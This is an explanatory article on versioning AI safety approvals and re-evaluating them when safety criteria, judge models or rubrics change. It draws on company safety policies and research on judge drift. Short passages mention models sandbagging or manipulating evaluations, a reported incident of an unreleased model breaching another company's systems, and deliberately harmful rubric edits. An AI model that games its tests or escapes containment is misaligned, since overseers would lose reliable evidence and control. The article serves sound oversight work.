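# Changing AI safety criteria during deployment: withdrawing earlier approvals and re-evaluating from a clean state

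## What a safety approval rests on

Before an AI system goes into use, somebody usually judges it against safety criteria, which are the rules, thresholds and grading instructions that define what is acceptable, and records an approval if it passes. The criteria later change as developers learn of new dangers, drop tests that measured the wrong thing, or move a threshold. By then, the models and permissions they approved earlier are already in use. Somebody has to find out which of the old approvals still count, and then re-evaluate without letting the first judgement influence the second.

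This problem is routine because criteria change often. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, surveyed these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included provisions for updates, but only nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. By July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had issued nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), five of them since February of that year. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was rewriting its main safety document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

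### Three levels of approval

The most visible approval is the release of a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a threshold, for instance by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, a Safeguards Report must describe the protections around the model. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

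A standing permission is a much smaller kind of approval, which one person can grant by pressing a key, without a report or a committee. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can act on a computer as well as answer questions, and it normally asks the user before running a command. The user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where npm test is the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code then saves a rule that covers future sessions anywhere in that code repository, whereas permission to edit files lapses when the session ends.

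At the lowest level, a judge (a person or an AI model) gives a verdict on a single output. For example, a chatbot drafts a reply about combining two medicines, and a monitoring model checks the draft against a rule on medical advice and allows it. OpenAI lists automatic blocking of unsafe responses, with human review where automation is not enough, among its possible safeguards. Developers can also use such verdicts as training labels. They collect thousands of judged answers and train the model to produce more like the ones the judge accepted, so the verdicts also affect future replies.

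The levels depend on each other. A model's test score is often a count of verdicts on single outputs, so a badly worded grading instruction at the lowest level can undermine a release decision at the highest.

### The parts of an approval

A usable safety approval records who judged the object acceptable, which version of the criteria and what evidence they used, and the conditions of use the judgment covers. It also records which authority accepted the finding and when that acceptance expires. If an approval says only that "the model is safe", nobody can check that claim a year later. A criteria version is one fixed, identifiable state of the criteria, so somebody must have recorded it. Each part of the approval can fail while the others stay the same.

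| Part | In the release of a model | A change that can undermine the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of the model, with its safeguards | The developer trains the model further |
| Judge | The people and grading models that scored the tests | A new grading model scores the same answers differently |
| Criteria version | The policy and thresholds in force that day | The developer lowers a threshold or adds a category of risk |
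| Evidence | Test results and reports from people who tried to break the safeguards | Somebody finds that a test missed what it was meant to measure |
| Conditions of use | The permitted users, tools and limits | The developer lets customers retrain the model |
| Authority | Whoever may accept the remaining risk | The decision turns out to need a higher body's consent |
| End date | A review date or a stated event | The date passes or the event occurs |

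It can be hard to define exactly what a safety approval covers. Claude Code's saved rule matches the text of a command such as npm test, but a file in the project determines what that command does. Anyone who edits the file can change what the user approved, and the rule will still match. External tools have the same weakness because a supplier can alter a tool after the user has accepted it. Models can also inherit approval from other models. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below its "High" threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. The approval of a whole family of models can therefore depend on one finding about the parent.

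Strictly, the judge is part of the criteria version, as is the threshold. It has its own row because organisations can replace the judge without changing the rules. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions, so approval of the same command comes from a different judge.

A statement that a model's risk of severe harm is acceptable means little unless it identifies the version of the criteria used, because definitions can differ even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

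Who must approve a safety decision can depend on the argument made for it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the company's Risk Reports, which periodically describe the dangers its models pose. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create, the company's policy requires explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

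The end date is the part of an approval most likely to be missing. The saved npm rule has none. An Anthropic Risk Report describes the situation as of a stated coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication, and a new report follows every three to six months. These dates show when the evidence was current but don't set an end to the approval. OpenAI comes closer to setting an end condition. When it accepts a model's risks, it records the reasonably foreseeable circumstances in which its justification may no longer hold. A later reviewer can check whether any of them have occurred, but the list covers only failures that somebody foresaw.

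### Three events that people confuse

An old approval can come into question because the criteria changed, the system or its use changed, or the evidence was bad from the start. The consequences differ in each case, but people tend to obscure this by calling all such approvals "out of date".

When the criteria change, an old approval may still be correct under the old criteria without showing that the model meets the new ones. The March 2025 edition of METR's survey records that OpenAI's original framework allowed deployment of models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. Two of OpenAI's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, had reached "medium" because they could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. In April 2025 OpenAI abolished the "low" and "medium" levels. An old "medium" has no equivalent on the new scale, so a reviewer has to check whether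 the existing evidence is enough to decide whether the model meets the new criteria. Sometimes it is. A change can also leave an approval unaffected. The same revision removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks, and this did not invalidate the approval of a model that had passed on persuasion.

When the system or its use changes, the criteria still stand, but the evidence describes the earlier configuration. OpenAI requires a new assessment when a significant change in deployment, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), means that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. European rules are similar. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a risk process that companies must run before a new release or a significant update. The old approval still covers the earlier configuration, so going back to that configuration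 may be enough to restore it.

Defective evidence is the worst of the three because the approval was weak from the start, so the developer has no earlier configuration it can safely return to. In the change log of its 2025 framework, OpenAI described as "flawed" its own method of assessing safeguards by re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model. OpenAI does not explain the flaw there, but it is probably that a model that refuses the test questions scores low, and the low score is little evidence of what a determined attacker could get out of it. A defect of this kind also weakens every other approval that relied on the same method.

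A review schedule built around only one of these events will miss the others. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and treats an update as unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. Under that exemption alone, a newly discovered fault in the tests would not prompt an update. To cover such a fault, OpenAI has to rely on its broader undertaking to update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined.

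Real cases mix the three. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited Astra together with what it called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported. So a system had become more capable, an incident had given reason to doubt existing assurances about containment, and OpenAI was revising the criteria themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework when that possibility arose.

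### Why invalidation is not a finding of danger

Invalidating an approval means it is no longer sufficient grounds for trusting a system, though the system may still turn out to be safe. On August 7, OpenAI expressed doubt about Astra rather than reporting a demonstrated capability. The company has been similarly cautious before, treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

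Some invented numbers make the logic plainer. Suppose that 80 of 100 systems meet the current criteria, and that a test passes 95 percent of those that do and 30 percent of those that do not. It passes 76 acceptable systems and 6 unacceptable ones, so a pass lifts the chance that a given system is acceptable from 80 percent to about 93. Now an engineer discovers that the grading script was broken and gave every system a pass. The chance drops back to 80 percent. It does not drop to zero, because a broken test carries no bad news about the systems. (Whatever exposed the fault might. If the engineer went looking because one of the systems had caused an accident, the accident is evidence in its own right.)

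If a system has not been shown to be unsafe, that is a reason not to announce that it failed, but it does not justify leaving everything running. Even an 80 percent chance that the system is safe may be far too low if it could do serious harm.

The opposite error, treating a later pass as proof that the first approval was right, is easier to make because it is comfortable. Suppose the engineer repairs the script, tests all 100 systems again, and 82 pass. That is good news about those 82, but it doesn't support their original approvals, since the broken script would have passed anything. A system may also pass the second time because the developer repaired it in between or because the criteria became looser. Managers who make this error have no reason to fix the process that produced the first approval, and whatever else that process approved stays in use unexamined.

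### Contaminated state

A fresh pass can also mean little if the earlier process influenced the new judgement. Contaminated state is anything that process left behind (a verdict, a memory, a file, a label, a trained habit) that can distort the re-evaluation. It has four carriers.

- The judge's knowledge of the old verdict can pull the new one towards it, unless somebody withholds the old verdict until the new judgement is in.
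- The tested system's memory and surroundings can hold notes, files and permissions from the earlier period, so that the system behaves as those leftovers lead it to until somebody clears them out.
- Training may have absorbed the old criteria through labels, and deleting the labels afterwards does not by itself remove the habits that they taught.
- Tests that have become familiar, to the model or to the people who repair it, can produce passes that reflect practice on those particular cases, which is why evaluators hold some cases back.

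Contamination is easy to overlook because a workspace can seem new when it isn't. For example, Claude Code's saved permissions also apply in a repository's worktrees, which are additional working copies of the same project. A tester who opened a worktree for a clean start would inherit the old npm rule. The npm command would run without a prompt, so the tester wouldn't learn whether the current user would have approved it.

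Reusing tests carries a further danger with capable models, because a model presumably recognises a test more easily if it has seen it before. OpenAI uses "sandbagging" to mean a model's ability and tendency to perform differently in an evaluation than under real conditions. Where it cannot overcome sandbagging, OpenAI assumes a conservative upper bound on what the model could do if it were not holding back. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always be able to make a strong case against sabotage by its models, because the models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

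## Recording which version of the criteria was applied

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a good example of recording criteria versions because the company keeps old editions online and appends a change log to the current one. The policy page, last updated on December 2, 2026, still lists version 3.4, from July, as the newest (Anthropic, 2026).

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
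|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First edition |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | New capability thresholds, a new meaning for "AI Safety Level", and full assessments every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; the AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider that security must withstand |
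| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite, introducing Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Reworded threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Automated research threshold revised again; coverage dates for Risk Reports |

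Some of these changes affect old approvals far more than others. Version 3.2 dealt only with oversight, so it does not affect any verdict on a model. Version 2.0 changed the meaning of a central term, "AI Safety Level" (ASL), which had covered both models and the safeguards around them but from October 2024 covered only safeguards. "ASL-2" in a note from 2023 may therefore classify a model, while in a note from 2025 it describes the protections around one.

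Version 2.0 also changed what it took to pass. Under version 1.0, a pass was based on the results of tests specified in advance, and evaluators had to leave a sixfold buffer for further scaling. Under version 2.0, evaluators had to argue that a model was far enough from the dangerous threshold, and a pass meant that someone had found their argument convincing.

### A threshold with four definitions

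On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, roughly the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company added that it was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with one based on compressing two years of AI progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling either the progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified capabilities. Version 3.4 clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools speed up research a great deal but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing down.

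An undated record from 2026 that says "below the AI R&D threshold" could be using any of four definitions. If the February finding was right, part of it carries over to the newer threshold, which can be crossed in two ways. A model that can't do entry-level research can't replace Anthropic's whole research staff, which is one of them. But the finding doesn't rule out the other, a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

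The change log is of limited help with old decisions. The entry for version 3.0, the largest change, is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate announcement by Anthropic (2026). In May 2026 the company's page offered redlines (copies with the changes marked) for four editions, but not for version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the first edition committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, but the log entry does not mention this commitment.

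Anthropic has described one of its version 3.1 edits in two ways. On its web page, it wrote that neither change in that version significantly altered the substance, but in the log it wrote that the new threshold wording "involves some substantive changes". For version 3.3, it wrote that the revised weapons threshold follows the threat more closely, but did not say whether a model would now cross it sooner or later.

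No entry lists the models that need to be re-evaluated. Anthropic comes closest in its entry for version 3.4, where it notes that its previous Risk Report already met a new rule on disclosing redactions. The Risk Reports give more detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on changes to the policy since the last report, including both revised thresholds. The policy also requires Anthropic to use these reports to reconsider certain decisions about using models internally in light of new information, though it's not obvious that a new threshold counts.

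### The version on paper and the version applied

A record can cite the correct version of the criteria even when staff did not fully follow it. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found four lapses. Staff finished a round of evaluations three days late. They replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks named in the policy with tasks they thought better, although on one reading the policy required a revision first. In some tests, they left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, they did not design the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

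Anthropic judged the risk from all four departures from the policy to be minimal. Still, a record that reads "evaluated under version 1.0" would mislead anyone who later compared that model's results with another's. The record should list the departures next to the policy's version number.

The record should also include the date on which the criteria took effect, because the publication date can be earlier or later. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which covers the rules for customers, appeared on October 8 and took effect on November 12, so for 35 days the newest published text was not in force. Conversely, Anthropic gave its staff a revised policy on reporting violations in February 2026 and posted it publicly on March 24.

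The same usage update gathered the rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section. They had been spread across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. According to Anthropic, the policy already prohibited the activity, so no verdict should change. But if a monitoring team had filed such cases under "elections", its next count of election violations would fall, and someone might mistake the reclassification for an improvement in behaviour.

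### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a version number, a date (April 15, 2025) and a change log of twelve items. In the log, OpenAI explains that the abolished levels "low" and "medium" had played no operational part in the work. But "medium" had been the highest level allowed for release, as Fortune (2025) reported. Both statements can be true, because the line that decided releases ran between "medium" and "high", and OpenAI kept a High threshold. OpenAI doesn't say in the log whether that line stayed in the same place.

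OpenAI also split its Model Autonomy category into three. It tracks AI self-improvement closely, but for now it only researches the other two, which are the ability to act over long periods without direction and the ability to survive and replicate. An old Model Autonomy score therefore doesn't correspond to any single category on the new list.

The version of the framework also doesn't identify the tests. The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework contains no details of the capability evaluations. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", the scores at which an automated test suggests that a model may be dangerous, but doesn't list them in the framework. Two models approved under version 2 could therefore have faced different tests with different pass marks.

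The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) introduced in May, is a second document to track. It has its own update procedure, so the two documents can change on different days.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, shows why the decision itself should include the version number. It announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and linked to the framework's April 2025 announcement. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework and had put some changes, including stronger monitoring during development, into practice before updating the text, as Axios reported. A careful reader can infer from the link that the old edition applied to Astra, but a version number would have made this explicit and would still identify the edition if OpenAI changed the linked page.

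### What a machine judge applies

AI models now apply many safety criteria, and their verdicts depend on more than the policy text, so they can change while the text stays the same. For example, a one-line rule for a chatbot might block advice on combining medicines if it could cause serious harm. The grading instructions based on this rule might require the judge model to weigh the reply as a whole or to fail it for a single dangerous sentence. If the instructions include worked examples in which three borderline replies are marked unsafe, the judge will probably mark a fourth the same way. Judge models also differ in how they interpret a word like "serious", and their settings control how much of a long conversation they read, how long they reason and how random their answers are. Finally, a threshold turns the judge's score into a verdict, so a reply with a danger score of 0.65 passes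 if the system blocks at 0.7 and fails if it blocks at 0.6.

Changing how the system uses the judge can change verdicts even when the policy and the model stay the same. Suppose a judge labels a borderline reply unsafe in 30 percent of repeated runs. To reduce the inconsistency, an engineer runs the judge three times and uses the majority verdict. The system now blocks the reply 21.6 percent of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). For another reply, which the judge labels unsafe 70 percent of the time, the blocking rate rises to 78.4 percent.

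Often more than one model judges the content. In a monitoring design that Anthropic described in October 2024, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, could scan content using little compute and trigger a closer analysis by the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Replacing the small model changes which cases reach the stronger one, so the record has to identify both.

### Classifiers that read the policy and classifiers trained on it

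The steps needed to apply a policy change depend on how the classifier is given the policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic, in which researchers write rules in plain language, have a model generate example conversations from those rules, and train classifiers on the examples. The rules are not an input to the classifier when it runs, so editing them has no effect until the developer generates new examples, retrains the classifier, sets the threshold again and tests the result. Until then, the policy in force differs from the one used to train the classifier, and the record needs both versions.

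OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models released in October 2025, takes a developer's written policy as input along with the content to be judged, and reasons about how the rules apply before giving a verdict. If the developer edits the policy, the new text applies to the next request without retraining. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

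The convenience has a drawback. Retraining produces a new classifier, which a team will normally test before using it, whereas anyone with access can edit a policy as quickly as they would correct a typo. It seems wise to treat each edit as a new version, to try it on a fixed set of judged examples first, and to store a fingerprint of the exact text with every verdict. (A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different code.)

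A classifier can also become part of the criteria. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers. Anyone checking this in a few years will need either the initial classifiers or results from attacks on them that a new team can repeat.

### Why checking the judge once is not enough

People who write criteria revise them as they use them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine industry practitioners who used a tool for building AI judges. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changed the criteria. They added new criteria when they met unexpected failures and reinterpreted old ones, a pattern the paper calls criteria drift. AI models have improved a lot since 2024, but the finding is about human graders, and a better model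 won't stop them from changing their minds as they grade. Grades given at the beginning and end of the same afternoon can therefore be based on different versions of the criteria.

Running the judge on a benchmark, the usual precaution after an edit, can miss a loss of accuracy in other domains. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) demonstrates this with edits to rubrics, the written grading instructions for AI judges. The edited rubrics still passed benchmark validation, but in other domains the judges' accuracy, measured against a trusted reference, fell by up to 9.5 percent for helpfulness and up to 27.9 percent for harmlessness. The paper calls this effect rubric-induced preference drift and finds that it carries over into models trained on the affected verdicts. The largest drops came from edits that were designed to cause them, as a hostile editor's might be, and an ordinary rewording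 would presumably do less damage. But a well-meaning editor who relies on the same validation wouldn't notice the damage either.

An average can hide such a shift. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 cases, 40 of them about medicines, and an edit makes the judge wrong on 12 more of those 40. Its accuracy on medicines drops by 30 percentage points, but its overall accuracy drops by only 1.2 points, and a small improvement elsewhere would cancel out the overall drop.

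Replacing the judge model raises a similar problem. Two judges that are each right on 900 of the 1,000 cases may make their 100 mistakes on different cases, so they disagree on 200 verdicts. A team that compares only the two accuracy figures will conclude that nothing has changed. The team should count the verdicts that changed and look at where they cluster.

A judge can also go out of date without being changed, because the models it grades have changed. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM Judges* (2025) tested this in mathematics, with judges fine-tuned on answers from particular models. Most of them had difficulty with answers from newer, stronger models and less trouble with answers from older ones. Continued training on newer answers gave a better balance between old and new than training on only one or the other. All the judges did somewhat worse on questions they had not seen in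 training. Safety questions often lack the clear right answers that mathematics has, so the size of the effect may not transfer. Even so, an approval record should probably state which models' outputs the team used to check the judge.

### A sample approval record

The record below belongs to an invented pharmacy chatbot. A judge has scored its replies to 400 risky questions about medicines.

| Field | Sample entry | Failure that the field prevents |
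|---|---|---|
| Object | Build 4.2, with fingerprints of the model, its instructions and its tools | A supplier updates the model, and the old approval goes on covering the name |
| Policy text | Medicines policy 3.1, with fingerprint; published October 8, in force from November 12 | A reader applies the newest text instead of the text in force |
| Grading instructions | File 8, including 12 worked examples | An editor changes the instructions while the policy number stays the same |
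| Judge | One dated version of the model; for a trained classifier, also the policy version behind its labels | A new judge scores differently, and nobody can explain the change |
| Settings | Whole conversation; average of three scores | An engineer changes the verdicts without touching the policy |
| Threshold | A reply fails at 0.70 or above; the build passes with at most 10 failures | A manager picks the pass mark after seeing the results |
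| Check on the judge | Agreed with pharmacists on 279 of 300 replies, and on 54 of the 60 about drug interactions; all replies from builds 4.0 to 4.2 | A good average hides a weak subject, or the team keeps using the judge on models it never checked |
| Evidence | All 400 replies with their scores; 7 failures | Only the word "pass" survives |
| Departures | Staff replaced 15 of the planned questions | A reader assumes that staff ran the tests exactly as planned |
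| Conditions of use | Adults only; no prescribing; no memory between sessions | Another team borrows the approval for a riskier use |
| Decision | Head of clinical safety, November 20, 2026, with reasons | Nobody can establish who accepted the risk |
| End | May 20, 2027, or any change to the fields above | The approval lasts until somebody happens to question it |
| History | Replaces record 41, which remains readable | Somebody overwrites the grounds for an earlier decision |

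The stored scores are likely to save the most work later. If the company lowers the failing score from 0.70 to 0.60, a reviewer only has to count the replies that scored between the two figures. Four such replies would bring the total to 11 failures, and build 4.2 would no longer pass. If the company replaces the judge instead, the old scores can't be reused, but the new judge can grade the 400 stored replies without anyone running the chatbot again.

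## Finding the earlier approvals that no longer hold

Few organisations have the resources to re-evaluate everything they have approved each time they change their safety criteria. To review less, they have to know which of those approvals the change could affect.

### What the direction of a change settles

If the criteria only tighten, anything that failed the old version also fails the new one, so old rejections stand. Old approvals need review because some of them may fail the new version. If the criteria only loosen, anything that passed the old version also passes the new one, so old approvals stand and old rejections need review. If the criteria tighten in one place and loosen in another, both groups need review.

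Suppose a pharmacy chatbot may not give doses for children under 12. Raising the age to 16 is a tightening. If the company also starts to allow doses printed on the packet of an ordinary painkiller, the new version is mixed. Even then, if a reply has to satisfy each clause separately, the company needs to recheck an approved reply only against the age clause, and a rejected reply only if the painkiller clause was among the reasons for rejecting it.

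For rules in a formal language, a computer can work out whether an edit loosened or tightened them. *Algorithms for Analysing Firewall and Router Access Lists* (2000) describes a tool that turns a firewall's old and new rules into logical formulas and lists the traffic that the new rules newly allow or refuse. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the same test for permissions in general. A new policy is strictly more permissive if it allows some request that the old one refused and refuses none that the old one allowed. This test would suit an agent's permission to read certain folders. A rule about "serious harm" has no such formula, so the team has to try both versions on stored cases. A single case that the old version refused and the new one allows shows that the edit didn't only tighten the rules, but finding no such case doesn't prove that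 it only tightened them.

Tightening the criteria at one level of approval can also loosen them at another. Suppose a build fails if the chatbot refuses more than 5 percent of permitted questions. A stricter content policy takes some questions off the permitted list, so refusals that used to count as needless become correct. A build that the team rejected for refusing too much may now pass.

### When the judge has changed as well

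This assumes that A_old and A_new differ only because the rules changed. But if a more lenient judge applies a stricter rule, it may accept replies that the old version rejected, and a team that didn't re-evaluate its old rejections would miss them.

Sometimes a new judge does move verdicts in only one direction. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared earlier and later versions of two AI models as reviewers of the same research papers. The share accepted fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Opus and 53 for Gemini. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance, so each replacement acted like a stricter standard. Repeat runs changed the verdict on at most five papers, so chance doesn't explain the drop.

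*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that updates to AI essay graders changed their severity by different amounts and in different directions, even within one model family. Setting a new threshold may not restore the old verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 and kept the prompt and threshold. Of the proposals selected as the top 30 percent, 59 percent changed, and the new judge gave 93 percent of all proposals the same score, so no threshold could separate them. The newer judge also may not be better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive judges in two model families and found a robust gain at only one step, between the two smallest models in one family.

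Reviewers can separate the effect of a new judge from the effect of new rules by changing one at a time on a sample of stored replies. For example, if the new judge rejects 80 of 1,000 approved replies under the old rules and 110 under the new rules, the change of judge accounts for the 80 and the change of rules for a net 30 more. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates the two causes in a similar way, by changing the judge model under a fixed prompt in one test and giving the same model a stricter prompt in another. If the new judge overturns many verdicts under the old rules, both earlier approvals and earlier rejections need review, whether the new rules are stricter or looser.

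### Following the links

Direction tells a team whether to look among its approvals or its rejections, but not which ones the changed clause affects. For that, the approval records need links. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed that engineers attach a manifest to each piece of safety evidence, listing the inputs behind it with their version numbers, along with the clause of the safety standard that requires it. Software can then flag any evidence that rests on an outdated input. They hadn't tested the idea on safety evidence, but programmers have long used tools that track versions in this way to decide which parts of a program to rebuild. Applied to AI approvals, the procedure would be:

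1. Link each approval to the clauses, grading instructions and evidence that the judge used, and to any earlier approvals it relied on.
2. When the criteria change, mark the clauses whose meaning changed. A clause that only moved to another section doesn't count.
3. Follow the links from the marked clauses to the approvals that used them.
4. Continue to whatever somebody built on those approvals, such as a model trained on the approved replies or a release decision that counted them.
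5. Decide what each item needs. An algorithm described in *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) labels every part of a safety argument "revise", "recheck" or "reuse".

Step 4 is easy to neglect because the connection can be several links long. In an example from Jaradat and Graydon, engineers test how long a component lasts, use the result to analyze how parts fail, and then use that analysis in an analysis of the whole system. The system analysis doesn't list the original test among its direct inputs.

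Following every link to the end would again mean reviewing everything, so the procedure needs a stopping rule. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir et al., 2024) describes one for a self-parking car. When a requirement changes, the software always re-runs the checks that use it directly, but it re-runs later checks only if the first results have changed. Suppose a chatbot build passed with 7 failures against a limit of 10, and two more replies now fail. The total of 9 is still a pass, so a reviewer can stop there for the release. The two replies still have to be dealt with, and a model trained on them has to be followed up, because training used the replies, not the total.

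If a dependency isn't recorded, an approval can stay in force after a change that should have ended it. One defence is to treat every change as relevant. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with selective tracking, which responds only to changes in listed dependencies. Both methods found the same 15 outdated approvals in 42 scripted business cases. In five further cases full of irrelevant events, treating every change as relevant led to 74 repeat decisions and five needless withdrawals, while selective tracking led to none of either. But the researchers, some of whom work for a vendor, wrote both the cases and the lists of dependencies, so the result doesn't show how often a real team would forget to list one. Where dependencies are unknown, they recommend treating more changes as relevant or asking a person.

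Many organisations have few links to follow. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering safety-critical systems, cites a report that engineers trace the effects of changes mostly by hand, sometimes with no record of what depends on what. These organisations can search for affected approvals instead. In the content moderation system described in *Case as Judge* (2026), a policy revision triggers a search of past cases by keyword and by similarity of meaning. Moderators inspect the results, correct the affected labels and keep a versioned list of affected cases.

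### Estimating what the search missed

Suppose a company has 10,000 approved outputs, of which 600 depend on a changed clause. A search tags 540 of the 600 and nothing else. Every tag is correct, so anyone who checks only the tagged outputs will find no errors. The 60 that the search missed are among the 9,460 untagged outputs.

To look for such misses, the company draws 300 of the 9,460 outputs at random and has people read them. Each draw has a 60 in 9,460 chance, or about 0.63 percent, of picking one of the 60 affected approvals that remain. The chance that the audit finds none of them is therefore about (1 − 60/9,460)^300, or 14.8 percent. (The exact figure is 14.4 percent, because the company doesn't draw the same output twice.)

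In practice the company doesn't know the number 60, so it has to estimate an upper limit from an audit that found nothing. It calculates the highest miss rate p at which a sample of 300 would still turn up no missed approvals at least 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, or just under 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same result. For 9,460 outputs, the upper limit is about 94 missed approvals, so the company can say with 95 percent confidence that its search found at least 85 percent of the affected approvals (540 out of 634).

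The number of outputs to read rises quickly as the bound tightens. The company would have to read about 460 outputs to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the 60, and about 2,450, roughly a quarter of the pool, to be equally confident that fewer than 10 remained. The calculation also depends on the auditors recognising every affected output they read. If they overlook one in ten, the bound after an audit of 300 that finds none rises from 1.0 to 1.1 percent.

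The company can find more of the missed outputs by looking where they are likely to be. Suppose that 45 of the 60 missed outputs are among the 1,000 that came closest to being tagged. If auditors read 200 of those 1,000, they should find about nine. They should still draw another 100 from the whole untagged pool, because the first sample won't help them find outputs that the search didn't recognise at all, perhaps because they are in another language. Each missed output is mainly useful for working out what is wrong with the search. If the output calls a drug by its brand name and the search used only the generic name, the company should correct the search and run it again.

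### Deciding what to review first

A search may tag more approvals than reviewers can review in a day. For each approval, let p be the chance that it fails the new criteria, h the expected harm per day if it fails and stays in use, and t the time a review takes. Each day the approval waits for review adds p × h of expected harm.

Now take two neighbours in the queue, X and Y. If X goes first, Y waits an extra t_X, at a cost of p_Y × h_Y × t_X. If Y goes first, X waits an extra t_Y, at a cost of p_X × h_X × t_Y. Putting X first is better when the cost of making X wait is the larger of the two. After dividing both sides by the two review times, that condition becomes:

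p_X × h_X / t_X > p_Y × h_Y / t_Y

The same comparison applies to every pair of neighbours, so reviewers should sort the whole queue by p × h / t (Smith's rule in scheduling theory). The harm figures below are invented points on a common scale.

| Approval | Chance of failing (p) | Harm per day if it fails (h) | Review time (t) | p × h per minute of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply on children's doses | 30% | 1,000 | 15 minutes | 20 |
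| Stock reply on hay fever tablets | 2% | 2,000 | 5 minutes | 8 |
| Agent's permission to edit prescription records | 10% | 2,500 | 60 minutes | 4.2 |

The agent's permission could cause the most harm per day, but it comes last because its review takes an hour. It is probably better to suspend the permission until it is reviewed, which reduces its h to zero in the meantime. The rule assumes that harm accumulates steadily, so it works poorly for rare and irreversible disasters. If other approvals depend on an item, its h should include the harm they could cause.

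### Invalidating at once or checking at the next use

Invalidating an approval only requires changing the record, so a team can do it immediately even if re-evaluation takes weeks. Whether the item may stay in use meanwhile is a separate decision. Immediate invalidation suits things in continuous use, such as a model that answers customers all day, because there is no obvious moment to check their approval again. But a team can invalidate only the approvals it has found, so in the audit example 60 approvals would stay marked as valid.

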